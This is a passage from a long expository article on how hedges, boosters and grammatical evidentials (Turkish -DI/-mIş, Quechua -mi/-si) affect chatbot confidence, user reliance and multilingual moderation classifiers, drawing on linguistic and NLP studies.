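| French | 23.7 | 16.0 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 62.8 | 62.7 |
| German | 22.2 | 15.4 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Japanese | 22.9 | 14.9 | 54.1 | 53.1 | 68.7 | 69.6 |

GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong less often than its answers as a whole, by about 6 percentage points in Mandarin (18 percent against 24) and 7 to 8 points in the other four languages. Its boosters therefore carried some information about accuracy, and roughly the same amount in each language. The Llama models' boosted answers were wrong about as often as the rest in every language, so their boosters carried almost no information about accuracy.

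The smaller Llama model got only 23 percent of the German questions right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, although Meta lists German as a supported language. That suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. The Llama labels came from the classifiers rather than from people.

A fair test of whether certainty cues cause a detector to misjudge a language would compare languages at equal chatbot accuracy. A chatbot that makes more mistakes in Mandarin will produce more confident mistakes there, even if Mandarin boosters work exactly like English ones.

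### How far people trust hedged answers

The second half of the study measured how readers act on these cues. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English or better, to compare each person's choices in two languages. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it.

As in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants decided whether to rely on a chatbot's answer after seeing only its opening words. The questions were hard geography trivia, such as the capital of Kiribati. Each person saw 30 openings in one language and then 30 in the other. Each set had 5 hedged openings, 15 moderate ones, 5 boosted ones, and 5 plain ones ("The answer is").

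People relied on boosted openings 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. The English figure combines all three groups of participants, so these percentages mix differences between languages with differences between people. When the researchers compared each person's choices in English and in their other language, French cues worked much like English ones. German speakers relied on boosters somewhat less in German than in English.

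Japanese differed more. The same people relied on answers with all three kinds of cue more in Japanese than in English. They were significantly more likely to rely on an answer despite a hedge when the hedge was in Japanese. The paper plots the size of this difference but does not give a number.

One explanation is that a hedge is weak evidence of doubt when hedging is normal. A Japanese reader who sees *to omou* ("I think") in most answers has less reason to treat it as a warning. Yet Japanese annotators had rated *X da to omou* as expressing weak certainty. People can evidently recognise a phrase as weak and still act on the answer. A detector trained on certainty ratings may therefore not predict which answers people will trust.

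This result rests on five hedged openings per language, so one or two unusually mild Japanese ones could have had a large effect. Bilingual people with advanced English may also respond differently from Japanese speakers who rarely read English. And the choice concerned geography trivia, where a mistake matters little.

### Why equal hedging would not mean equal risk

Rathi and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the error rate of boosted answers by the rate at which people rely on boosted openings. For GPT-4o, the estimated risk is 7.5 percent in English, 8.7 in French, 9.6 in German and 11.7 in Japanese. The Japanese figure is nearly 1.6 times the English one, even though GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese.

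But this measure covers only answers with a booster. It doesn't include how often boosters occur, or the wrong answers that people trust despite a hedge. The chance that someone relies on a wrong answer overall is a sum over every kind of wording $m$:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_m p(m)\,p(\text{wrong}\mid m)\,p(\text{rely}\mid m)$$

Developers who gave every language the same mix of hedges and boosters would equalise only the first factor. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 hedged and 500 boosted answers in both English and Japanese. If 30 percent of the hedged answers and 15 percent of the boosted ones are wrong, each language has 150 hedged errors and 75 boosted errors. Suppose also that English readers rely on 10 percent of hedged answers, about the rate Zhou and colleagues found, and Japanese readers rely on 30 percent, an invented figure. For boosted answers, the example uses the study's reliance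 rates of 66 percent in English and 79 percent in Japanese.

English readers would then rely on about 65 wrong answers (15 hedged and 50 boosted), and Japanese readers on about 104 (45 hedged and 59 boosted). Most of the difference comes from hedged answers, which a booster detector would ignore. A filter that treated hedged claims as less dangerous would also be too lenient in Japanese. To equalise the risk, developers would have to know how readers of each language respond to hedged and boosted wording.

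The product the researchers report is also an estimate. It multiplies error rates from MMLU by reliance rates from geography trivia, and it assumes that people trust wrong answers as readily as right ones. The researchers did not measure how often participants accepted mistakes in real GPT-4o answers.

### Newer models and numerical confidence

No published study appears to have repeated either half of the experiment with newer models. The closest later work is about numerical confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to its chosen answer. This signal differs from wording, but the two studies below show what can happen when a company applies an English threshold to other languages.

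In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that choose among fixed options, such as harmful or harmless, in 14 languages. For each model, they set a confidence threshold so that the answers it accepted in English were 95 percent accurate. The same threshold gave 93.6 percent accuracy in German, 93.5 in French, 93.1 in Chinese and 90.0 in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers was twice as high in Tamil as in English. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8.

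A threshold can also fail by being too strict. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial classifiers on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. A classifier handled a request automatically if its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise sent it to a person. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with confidence of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so it handled only the English request automatically. Even among requests that a classifier got right in both English and another language, the English version met the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

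The two findings are compatible. Outside English, confidence can drop enough to send many correct answers to reviewers, but not enough to keep extra errors out of the answers that still pass. In the Tamil test, the share of answers that passed fell from 85 to 80 percent, while the error rate among passing answers doubled.

GPT-4o used far more hedges in Japanese than in English. But among requests that gpt-6-luna got right in both languages, the English version passed the numerical confidence threshold only about 2 percentage points more often than the Japanese one, the smallest gap for any of the 50 languages. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but a language's hedging habits seem to be a poor guide to how often its requests will pass a numerical threshold.

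The source of a translation can also change the apparent gap between languages. Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions translated by people and by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons, perhaps because it stayed closer to the English. In Rathi and colleagues' study, people had checked the Japanese questions, but the French, German and Mandarin ones came directly from Google Translate, so some of the extra errors in those three languages may be due to the translation.

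Few studies have tested how readers respond to newer models' wording. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) proposes a way to make models' numerical confidence more accurate across languages, but acknowledges that only a user study could show whether this helps people make better decisions.

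## Turkish: a past-tense ending that depends on the source

The hedges and boosters that Rathi and colleagues compared are all optional in English. Turkish speakers describing a past event usually have to choose between two verb endings, *-DI* and *-mIş*, and *-mIş* signals that they learned of the event indirectly. The capital letters stand for sounds that change to match the rest of the word. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?*, a study of Turkish- and English-speaking children, lists eight spellings of *-DI* (such as *-di*, *-du* and *-tı*) and four of *-mIş*.

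### One sentence with two endings

Meriçli, in *Indirect Evidence in Denotation & Discourse*, gives this pair:

| Turkish | Word for word |
|---|---|
| *Hakan eve erken gel-di.* | Hakan to-home early come-PAST |
| *Hakan eve erken gel-miş.* | Hakan to-home early come-INDIRECT |

Both sentences mean "Hakan came home early". A speaker who has only noticed Hakan's briefcase in the living room, or heard the news from his sister, would say *gelmiş*. Saying *geldi* in either situation would mislead the listener.

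Traditional grammars describe *-DI* as the ending for events the speaker witnessed and *-mIş* as the ending for those she inferred or heard about. *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Turkish* (Şener 2011) defends a version of this view, in which *-DI* marks direct evidence as well as past time. Someone who watched Usain Bolt race says *koştu* ("he ran"), while someone who only sees him sweating in a television interview afterwards, or hears about the race on the news, says *koşmuş*. A spectator who also heard about the race from a friend still says *koştu*, because her own observation is the best evidence she has.

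Other words can narrow the meaning. According to Şener, adding *dün* ("yesterday") to *koşmuş* leaves only the hearsay reading. Şener argues that *-mIş* works like the English present perfect when it marks an inference, and English speakers don't say "He has run yesterday" either. The letters of *-mIş* don't indicate the source in the ending *-mIştI*, as in *gitmişti* ("he had gone"), or in *doğmuştur*, a form Meriçli quotes from an online answer to a homework question. A program that searched Turkish text for the four spellings would still count these forms as hearsay or inference.

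### Is *-DI* a claim to have been there?

Many linguists doubt that *-DI* marks direct evidence. Johanson, in *Turkic indirectivity*, calls the claim that forms like *geldi* consistently signal direct experience "clearly fallacious" and treats *-DI* as a past tense that doesn't mark source. Meriçli agrees, and attributes the impression of direct evidence to the listener's inference. An English speaker who says "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, because she could have said "all". In the same way, a Turkish speaker who uses *-DI* suggests that she saw the event, because she could have used *-mIş*.

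Much everyday usage supports this side. Turkish speakers say *Atatürk Selanik'te doğdu* ("Atatürk was born in Thessaloniki") about a birth in 1881 that they didn't witness, yet they normally say *doğmuş* about their own grandfather's birth. According to Meriçli, *-mIş* marks evidence that is second-best or worse compared with what someone could realistically get. A well-known fact doesn't call for *-mIş*, but a pupil who has only just learned that fact may use *doğmuş* when asking others to confirm it.

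Tuğlacı (2019), in *Kanıtsallık Kategorisi Açısından -DI Biçimbirimi*, describes a child whose father comes home at the same time every evening. When the doorbell rings, the child runs to the door and shouts *Babam geldi!* ("Dad's home!"). If it turns out to be an aunt, the child says *Teyzem gelmiş!* ("It's my aunt!"). The child uses *-DI* for someone still behind the door and *-mIş* for someone in plain sight, the reverse of what the traditional reading predicts. Tuğlacı attributes the choice to expectation, saying that speakers often use *-DI* for indirect information when they feel sure of it, and *-mIş* when something surprises them.

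The choice of ending also depends on the type of text. History and journalism mostly use *-DI*, while gossip and fairy tales mostly use *-mIş*. Tuğlacı notes that a news report of a forest fire uses *Orman yangını çıktı* ("A forest fire broke out"), while a viewer passing the news on says *çıkmış*. A misinformation filter that treated *-mIş* as a sign of rumour could therefore flag a viewer who honestly repeated a true story and pass a fabricated article written in the style of a newspaper.

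*-mIş* does not reliably express doubt either. Johanson says that it can suggest reservations and that speakers can use it to avoid vouching for a claim, but denies that it marks doubt. In one of Meriçli's examples, someone who has heard that a cow is sick says *İnek hastaymış*, whether or not she believes it. Speakers also use the ending to soften an opinion. Doubling it gives a clearer signal. Şener argues that *-mIş-mIş* shows that the speaker does not believe the claim, and Johanson associates it with rumour and gossip.

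Speakers outside Turkey may use the endings differently. Arslan, Bastiaanse and Felser (2015), in *Looking at the evidence in visual world*, tested 61 adults in Berlin, who listened to sentences while looking at pairs of photographs that supported one ending or the other. Monolingual visitors from Turkey understood both endings equally well. Turkish-German bilinguals were slower and less accurate with *-DI*, including those who learned German only after the age of 13. Arslan and colleagues also review a study of Turkish-Dutch bilinguals who often used *-DI* where the context called for *-mIş*. A classifier that learned the endings from text written in Turkey might therefore infer too much about the source from a *-DI* written in Berlin or Rotterdam.

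### How trust in a source affects the ending

In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (April 2026), Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether speakers also choose the ending according to how much they trust a source. They asked 75 native speakers living in Turkey to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Other sources ranged from trusted ones, such as the Official Gazette and a hospital notice board, to doubtful ones, such as an anonymous Telegram group and a passer-by. A separate group had already rated the sources for credibility, and the researchers revised or removed any sentences where the ratings didn't differ as intended.

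Each participant completed 20 sentences with trusted sources, 20 with doubtful ones and 20 unrelated sentences. That gave 1,500 trials in each of the two main conditions.

| Completion | Trusted source (%) | Doubtful source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *-DI* | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| *-mIş* | 23.1 | 33.9 |
| Anything else | 28.4 | 29.5 |

People used *-mIş* more often and *-DI* less often when the source was doubtful, while the share of other completions hardly changed. When Karakaş and Şimşek compared only sentences with matching content, the odds of people choosing *-DI* over *-mIş* were about twice as high with a trusted source as with a doubtful one.

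Every sentence credited its information to somebody else, so the type of source was the same throughout. *-DI* was the more common ending even when the source was a stranger in the street, though it should have been rare in both conditions if it were only for events the speaker had witnessed. The choice of ending evidently depends on trust as well as on the type of source. Karakaş and Şimşek explain this by speaker commitment, or how far a speaker vouches for a claim. They don't think the experiment settles whether *-DI* is a direct evidential or a plain past tense.

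Style could also explain part of the result. The trusted sources were official announcements, and the doubtful ones were mostly people chatting. Given Tuğlacı's observations about news and gossip, participants may have finished each sentence in the style of its source. An experiment could separate the two explanations by including an official source with a record of false announcements and a neighbour who is always right.

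Whatever the cause, a single ending is weak evidence of how much someone trusts a source. A program that guessed "trusted" for every *-DI* in this experiment and "doubtful" for every *-mIş* would have been right 58 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

### Ten language models on the same task

Karakaş and Şimşek then tested ten language models on 200 sentences, half with trusted sources and half with doubtful ones, using three prompt formats. In the open format, the models had to supply a suitable verb. In the past-tense format, they had to supply a word that fitted the past tense. In the forced-choice format, they had to choose between the same verb with *-DI* as option A and with *-mIş* as option B. Karakaş and Şimşek ran every sentence three times per model in each format.

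In the table, "usable" is the percentage of answers with one of the two endings. "Shift" is the percentage of usable answers with *-DI* when the source is trusted minus the percentage when it is doubtful. A positive shift is in the same direction as the human one. The first row gives the human results.

| | Open: usable | Open: shift | Past tense: usable | Past tense: shift | Choice: usable | Choice: shift |
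|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.0 | +15.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.5 | +9.6 | 96.0 | +13.4 | 96.5 | +12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-TR | 47.2 | +6.9 | 91.0 | +2.2 | 100.0 | +16.0 |
| Orbita | 40.3 | −14.0 | 22.0 | +18.1 | 100.0 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | +5.7 | 32.5 | −3.2 | 100.0 | +4.0 |
| Novus-7B | 21.3 | +2.9 | 28.0 | −9.5 | 100.0 | +1.0 |
| WiroAI-8B | 16.8 | −3.7 | 24.5 | −2.0 | 99.5 | +4.2 |
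| GPT-OSS-20B-Astro | 11.3 | −20.4 | 27.5 | −9.7 | 99.5 | +10.9 |
| GPT2-TR-10M | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | – |
| Turkcell-7B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | +7.0 |
| Trendyol-7B | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | – | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Google's Gemma-3-27B was the most consistent model. In the open format, its use of *-DI* fell from 98.5 percent with trusted sources to 88.9 percent with doubtful ones. People's use fell from 67.7 to 51.8 percent, excluding other completions. Gemma therefore shifted in the same direction as people but used *-DI* far more often.

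Orbita, a smaller model, moved in the opposite direction in the open format, from 67.5 to 81.5 percent. This reversal looks unreliable, because Orbita moved in the human direction in both other formats. The statistical test for the open format also counted all three answers to a sentence separately, even though the researchers had used a setting that makes repeated answers very similar. This makes the evidence for both Orbita's and Gemma's shifts look stronger than it is. But Gemma's shift was also statistically significant in the past-tense format, where each sentence counted only once.

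Several models gave too few usable answers in the first two formats to support any conclusion about trust. In the open format, Turkcell-7B gave seven usable answers out of 600, all with *-DI*, and Trendyol-7B gave none.

Forced choice solved this problem for every model except the tiny GPT-2. Of the nine others, eight shifted in the same direction as people, and Trendyol chose *-mIş* every time. Since *-mIş* was always option B, Trendyol's answers may reflect a bias toward that letter. No shift remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several models. Karakaş and Şimşek also scored the models on how often they paired *-DI* with trusted sources and *-mIş* with doubtful ones. Most scored between 50 and 58 percent, which the researchers describe as close to chance.

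But the guessing program showed that people would score only 58 percent by that measure. With 100 sentences per condition, a rough calculation suggests that a shift as large as the human one would fail the corrected test more than half the time. The forced-choice results are therefore weak evidence on whether the best of these models are less sensitive to trust than people. The stronger evidence of a gap is that most models' shifts changed size or direction with the prompt format.

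Karakaş and Şimşek also looked inside two of the models and measured how much weight each gave, just before answering, to the words naming the source. In Gemma-3-27B the weight differed consistently between trusted and doubtful sources, but in the smaller Gemma the difference was weak and unstable. They treat this analysis as exploratory, partly because the phrases naming the sources differed in length.

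All ten models are small or mid-sized, and they had to produce or choose an ending, so the results do not show how a frontier model or a safety classifier would read the endings in someone else's message. Reading may well be easier. Karakaş and Şimşek cite work in which models had more trouble producing the right Turkish inflection than recognising it.

Nobody seems to have published the same test on newer models, so it is unclear whether they respond in the same way to *-mIş*. The nearest evidence is Jhang's English experiment on hearsay, in which gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash were among the models that gave hearsay less weight. Current models can therefore take wording about a source into account in English.

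### Translating into English before classifying

A company whose best classifier works in English may prefer to translate Turkish messages and classify the translations. The classifier then doesn't need to understand *-mIş*, but the translator does. The verbs *gitti* and *gitmiş* can both become "he went". The toy score from earlier adds a point for a booster, which here includes "obviously", and subtracts one for a hedge, so a message's score depends on the words the translator chooses.

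| Turkish | English translation | Toy score |
|---|---|---|
| *Gitti.* | He went. | 0 |
| *Gitmiş.* | He went. | 0 |
| *Gitmiş.* | Reportedly, he went. | −1 |
| *Gitmiş.* | Obviously, he went. | +1 |

Johanson gives both "reportedly" and "obviously" as possible translations of such forms, so one Turkish verb can receive every score on the scale. When the translator leaves out the source, no improvement to the English classifier can bring it back. If $t$ is the translation system and $c$ is the classifier, then

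$$t(\textit{gitti}) = t(\textit{gitmiş}) \;\Rightarrow\; c(t(\textit{gitti})) = c(t(\textit{gitmiş})).$$

How much the English translation loses depends on the dispute about *-DI*. If *-DI* is a plain past tense, "he went" is a fair translation of *gitti*, and only *gitmiş* loses something. If Şener is right, both lose something, because "he went" doesn't show that the speaker who said *gitti* saw him go.

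Adding "apparently" to the translation of *gitmiş* keeps some of the meaning but can overstate the doubt. In English, "Apparently he went" may leave a listener wondering whether he did. The Turkish speaker may have heard it from his wife and be quite certain. Meriçli warns that "apparently" is not always a satisfactory translation, and Şener cites a similar warning from earlier work. The word doesn't work at all when *-mIş* expresses surprise. *Erken gelmişsin!*, said to a guest on the doorstep, means "You're here early!", and "Apparently you came early" would sound odd or sarcastic. Adding "apparently" could also lower the translation's score if an automatic judge graded it, since most of the judges in the EMBER experiments penalised hedges.

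Translation will do less damage when other words identify the source. All of Karakaş and Şimşek's test sentences included *göre* ("according to"), which translates easily into English. The type of message also matters. Johanson points out that Turkish doesn't combine markers like *-mIş* with commands, so translating a direct request for dangerous instructions would lose no such marker. The risk is greater for rumours, accusations and reports of events, where a moderator may need to know whether the writer is making a claim or passing one on.

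### How often translation loses such distinctions

*Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) documents the same kind of loss in translation from English into German. The researchers looked for pairs of different English sentences that a translation system turned into the same German sentence. Tense was one of the distinctions often lost, in 54 pairs. They then built a system that favours translations from which a reader could recover the original. It kept more distinctions and scored better on a standard measure of translation quality. A similar system might translate *gitti* and *gitmiş* differently, but it could do so by adding an "apparently" that expresses too much doubt.

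*Lost in Translation* (2018) describes a case closer to evidentials, from Wixarika, an indigenous language of Mexico. The most frequent meaningful units in the paper's Wixarika text were two markers of assertion, *p+* and *p*. Spanish has no direct equivalent, so translations mostly ignored them. According to the paper, this makes translating from Spanish into Wixarika even harder, because the Spanish doesn't show which marker to use.

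Guard models trained on safety data translated from English face the same difficulty, because the translation system has to choose the ending without knowing which is correct. If it favors *-DI* as strongly as most of Karakaş and Şimşek's models did when writing freely, the training data for a Turkish guard model will contain few examples of *-mIş*. This is a conjecture, since those were general language models rather than translation systems.

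*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study of how often evidential meaning survives translation. The paper presents Meta's translation system for more than 1,600 languages, but in this study people translated the texts, which were 120 paragraphs written in Russian or Spanish. The researchers checked whether ten linguistic features were still present in the English. Evidential meaning survived in 80 percent of cases from Russian and in all cases from Spanish.

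These figures are probably close to a best case. Russian and Spanish express the source with separate words, which a translator can replace with English ones, and the translators had written the paragraphs themselves. The study's other results suggest, by analogy, that a translation of *gitmiş* would nearly always keep the past tense but could easily lose the source. Past tense survived in 94 to 97 percent of cases, because English has a past tense too. Unusual word order, which Russian and Spanish use for emphasis, survived in only 18 percent of cases from Russian and none from Spanish, because English word order is more rigid.

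Alastruey and colleagues recorded other losses of this kind in notes attached to the texts. For example, if a translation no longer showed that a character was male, the translator added this to the note. A moderation system could do the same for *-mIş* by sending the English classifier "he went" with a note that the writer learned this indirectly. The classifier would need training on such notes, including cases where indirect information is perfectly reliable. Otherwise it might treat the note as another hedge.

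## Quechua: repeating a claim without asserting it

The Turkish ending *-mIş* covers both inference and hearsay. Quechua, a family of languages with 8 to 10 million speakers in and around the Andes, usually has a separate marker for each. In *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua*, Faller (2002) argues that the hearsay marker used around Cuzco, in southern Peru, lets speakers pass on a claim without asserting it. A moderation system that measures only how certain a writer sounds cannot represent whether the writer is asserting a claim or only passing it on.

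### One sentence with three markers

| Quechua | Claim | Speaker's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| *Para-sha-n-mi.* | It is raining. | She sees the rain. |
| *Para-sha-n-chá.* | It might be raining, or must be. | She has worked it out or is guessing. |
| *Para-sha-n-si.* | It is raining. | Somebody told her. |

*Para* means "rain", *-sha* marks ongoing action, and *-n* the third person. Faller calls *-mi* the direct marker, *-chá* the conjectural and *-si* the reportative. All three are clitics that can attach to almost any kind of word. *-si* often shortens to *-s*, and *-mi* to *-n*, which looks just like the third-person ending in *parashan*. Searching for the letters would therefore be unreliable here too, even if a language model had no trouble splitting the word.

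Speakers can leave the markers out. A bare *Parashan* usually suggests the same grounds as *-mi*, but in a story told with *-si*, listeners take it as hearsay too. A classifier that processes one sentence at a time would miss the hearsay meaning.

"Direct" is a loose name for *-mi*, since speakers can use it for things they didn't witness. In Faller's account, it shows that the speaker has the best possible grounds for the kind of claim she is making. To use *-mi* when saying that Pilar ate bread, the speaker must have seen it happen. To say that her own sister went to Lima, she needs only her sister's word. To say that there are elephants in Africa, she must have learned it from an authority such as a teacher and know enough to say more about it. Somebody who had only heard about the elephants, and didn't know that Africa is a continent, would use *-si*.

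*-chá* can mark anything from a firm conclusion to a guess. Faller considers it the only one of the three that expresses epistemic modality as well as source, because it turns "it is raining" into "it is possibly raining".

### Why *-si* doesn't vouch for a claim

One of Faller's speakers used *-si* to report that some people had left her a lot of money, then added that they hadn't left her a single *sol*, the Peruvian currency. She wasn't contradicting herself, because she was only repeating their claim about the money. Speakers can also say "It is raining" with *-si* and add "but I don't believe it". In English, "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, because people who assert something normally present themselves as believing it.

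Quechua speakers can't use *-si* and then deny that anyone told them the claim. Using the marker commits them to there being a report, whether or not the report is true.

The suffix *-si* doesn't indicate how likely the speaker thinks a report is to be true, so it isn't a hedge. English speakers can't say "It may be raining, but it isn't", because "may" presents rain as possible. *-si* doesn't present the reported claim as even possible, but speakers also use it for reports they fully believe. They can combine it with *-puni*, "certainly", to say that they heard Pilar is at school and are sure of it.

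*-si* can still suggest doubt. Suppose Pilar tells a friend that she will go to Cuzco tomorrow. The friend could pass this on with *-mi*, since Pilar's word is the best evidence available. If the listener knows that Pilar and the friend spoke, the friend's use of *-si* suggests that the friend doesn't really believe her. To detect this doubt, a classifier would need to take into account that the friend could have used *-mi*.

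### Does an evidential express certainty?

Aikhenvald's view is that evidentials mark the source of information, not its reliability. A detector built on this view would give all three markers a certainty score of zero and record the source separately.

Faller also separates source from certainty, but she adds an account of what speakers do when they use each marker. She draws on speech act theory, which treats an utterance as an act such as asserting, asking or promising. Each act has sincerity conditions, which are the states of mind or facts that must hold for the speaker to perform it sincerely. She also assigns assertions a strength, with a plain assertion at zero.

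| Marker | Act | Sincerity condition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asserts that it is raining | She believes it. | 0 |
| *-mi* | Asserts that it is raining | She believes it and has the best possible grounds. | +1 |
| *-chá* | Asserts that it is possibly raining | She believes it is possible, from her own reasoning. | −1 |
| *-si* | Presents the claim that it is raining | Somebody else asserted it. | none given |

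Faller writes the condition for *-si* as

$$\exists s_2\,[\mathrm{Assert}(s_2,p)\wedge s_2\notin\{h,s\}]$$

This means that some person $s_2$, who is neither the hearer $h$ nor the current speaker $s$, asserted the claim $p$. The formula doesn't require the current speaker to believe anything. It excludes the hearer because Quechua speakers can't use *-si* to report a hearer's own assertion back to them. For example, if Pilar promises someone potatoes and forgets, that person can't use *-si* to remind her.

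Faller's strengths resemble the toy score from earlier, with a point added for *-mi* and one subtracted for *-chá*. But *-si* has no strength value, because the speaker isn't asserting anything. A detector that scored *-si* as −1 would treat a claim the writer doesn't make as one the writer makes weakly. The detector would need a second label showing whose claim it is.

Faller admits that her account of *-si* is inelegant. It adds "presentation" to the five basic kinds of act in the standard theory, and the linguist Stephen Levinson objected to increasing their number. A better theory may replace her account, but it would still have to explain how the speaker could report the gift of money and immediately deny it.

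In *From source of information to speaker commitments*, Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech (2025) propose that *-mi* strengthens a public commitment. Their evidence comes from two other Quechuan languages, Upper Napo Kichwa in the Ecuadorian Amazon and Conchucos Quechua in central Peru. Unlike a belief, which involves only a person and a claim, a commitment also involves an addressee, who can hold the speaker responsible if the claim proves false.

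In one of their Conchucos examples, a mother uses *-mi* to say that her daughter is asleep in another room, although she hasn't checked. In another, someone shakes a closed box and uses *-mi* when guessing that it contains a marker pen. Speakers in Cuzco could not use *-mi* with such partial evidence.

A third example comes from an experiment in which two people compared maps without seeing each other's. One man used *-mi* to say that the pot was a little below the bat. Later he used *-chi*, which marks conjecture, to say that the bat was above the pot. His map hadn't changed, so his belief about it probably hadn't either. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech explain the switch as a weaker commitment to the claim, perhaps because his partner had the map with the correct route.

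If they are right, a detector could reasonably count *-mi* as a booster in these two languages. The score would then measure how firmly a writer commits to a claim, not how likely it is to be true. But the detector could attribute that commitment to the wrong person, because Upper Napo Kichwa speakers normally report other people's words with *-mi* and a verb of saying. In one recorded conversation, a woman names a thief this way, presenting the accusation as someone else's. A detector that added a point for *-mi* would treat it as her own emphatic claim.

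The proposal covers *-mi* but not Cuzco *-si*. It also has difficulty with sentences that combine *-mi* with "it seems" or "I believe". It predicts that these sentences express a strong commitment to a mere possibility, but the word order doesn't clearly support that reading, and Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech leave the question open.

They also cite evidence that the strength of a plain assertion varies between languages. In Hungarian, a plain assertion may be weaker than one with a verb of belief, the reverse of English. A detector that translated "I think" into Hungarian and kept its English score could therefore rate the stronger claim as the weaker one.

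Grzech and Bergqvist (2025), in *Epistemicity in language*, argue that linguists spent too long debating whether evidentials mark a speaker's source of information or certainty. In recorded conversations, speakers also use evidentials to negotiate who has the right to know something, or whether knowledge is shared. Grzech and Bergqvist's examples include Tuyuca, an Amazonian language whose evidentials linguists often cite as marking only the source of information. The choice between two of its visual markers seems to depend partly on whether an event is public and predictable, like a football match, or somebody's unpredictable behaviour. None of these accounts supports reading every evidential as a point on a single scale of certainty.

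### Using words and mentioning them

English writers also repeat claims that aren't their own. Philosophers distinguish using words to say something from mentioning them to talk about them. Someone who writes "The vaccine changes your DNA" is using the words to make a claim, while someone who writes "The claim that the vaccine changes your DNA is false" is mentioning the claim to reject it.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* tested whether English-language systems handle this difference. The researchers used 1,826 pairs, each made up of a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. The longest run of words shared by a reply and its statement averaged 3.4 words. The researchers asked some models whether each text used or mentioned the problematic language. In a second task, those models and several dedicated classifiers judged whether each text was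 hate speech or misinformation. The table shows results from the second task.

| Task and system | Opposing replies wrongly flagged (%) | Harmful statements missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4 | 77.8 |
| Hate speech: Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| Hate speech: GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Hate speech: GPT-4 | 8.9 | 20.0 |
| Misinformation: RoBERTa fake news | 97.9 | 5.1 |
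| Misinformation: GPT-3.5-turbo | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Misinformation: GPT-4 | 10.2 | 8.0 |

These systems are now old. The RoBERTa classifier flagged nearly everything, so we can learn little about quotation from its errors. GPT-4's errors are more informative. It flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it had mistaken for use in the first task, but only 4.5 percent of those it had recognised as mention. This could simply be because some replies were difficult in both tasks.

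Another experiment provides better evidence that the distinction itself matters. The researchers added a definition of use and mention to GPT-4's instructions and told it that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful. The share of wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9 to 5.4 percent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 7.3 percent for misinformation. When they also added worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the rates fell to 1.6 and 4.2 percent. GPT-4 then caught slightly fewer of the harmful statements, with detection falling from 80.0 to 77.6 percent for hateful ones and from 92.0 to 89.6 percent for false ones.

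Without the extra instructions, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6 percent of the hate-speech replies with quotation marks and 7.2 percent of those without. For misinformation, the figures were 25.0 and 9.8 percent. But the published percentages imply that only seven of the hate-speech replies and about twenty of the misinformation replies had quotation marks. The researchers also suggest that people quote directly when the original language is more severe, and that severity could itself attract more flags.

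The systems made fewer mistakes when misinformation replies contained strong words of rejection, such as "fake" or "lying". The Quechua reportative *-si* neither rejects a claim nor endorses it, so a system that relies mainly on open disagreement to tell repeating a claim from asserting it could treat a claim with *-si* as the writer's own. But the English study included only replies that opposed the claims they mentioned, so flagging them was always an error, whereas flagging a rumour told with *-si* may be the right decision.

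### The same rumour with *-mi* and with *-si*

Suppose a woman near Cuzco hears at the market that water from a new well is making children ill. The rumour is false, but she doesn't know that. She hasn't seen any sick children or spoken to anyone who treated them.

If she posts the story with *-mi*, she overstates her evidence. With *-si* she describes it honestly, and she can add either that she doubts the story or that everyone should avoid the well. If the earlier rumour filter counted *-mi* as a booster and *-si* as a hedge, it would flag the *-mi* post and pass the *-si* one.

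Yet both posts could lead families to give up clean water for a dirty river, because people act on reports. In an example from Faller, someone in a windowless office has heard that it is raining and uses *-si* to warn a colleague who is about to go for a walk. The speaker presents another person's claim, but she expects her colleague to take it seriously.

A *-si* post could do more damage than a *-mi* post. In an invented example, the *-mi* post reaches 200 people and 30 percent of them, or 60 people, believe it. Only 15 percent of readers believe the *-si* post, but people share it more freely because they aren't vouching for it, so it reaches 600 people and 90 believe it.

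A reportative shouldn't automatically excuse a post. It is relevant to whether the writer lied, so a platform might reasonably decide not to penalise her account. But whether to limit the post's spread depends more on what it claims and what readers are likely to do. The suffix *-si* also doesn't guarantee that a real source exists, since storytellers use it by convention in folktales, including ones they have made up.

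In the Kichwa conversation about theft, presenting the accusation as a quotation helped the woman save face. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech still argue that she made a public commitment, which her listener accepted. The person she named might have faced much the same consequences as if she had accused them directly.

### How platforms moderate Quechua

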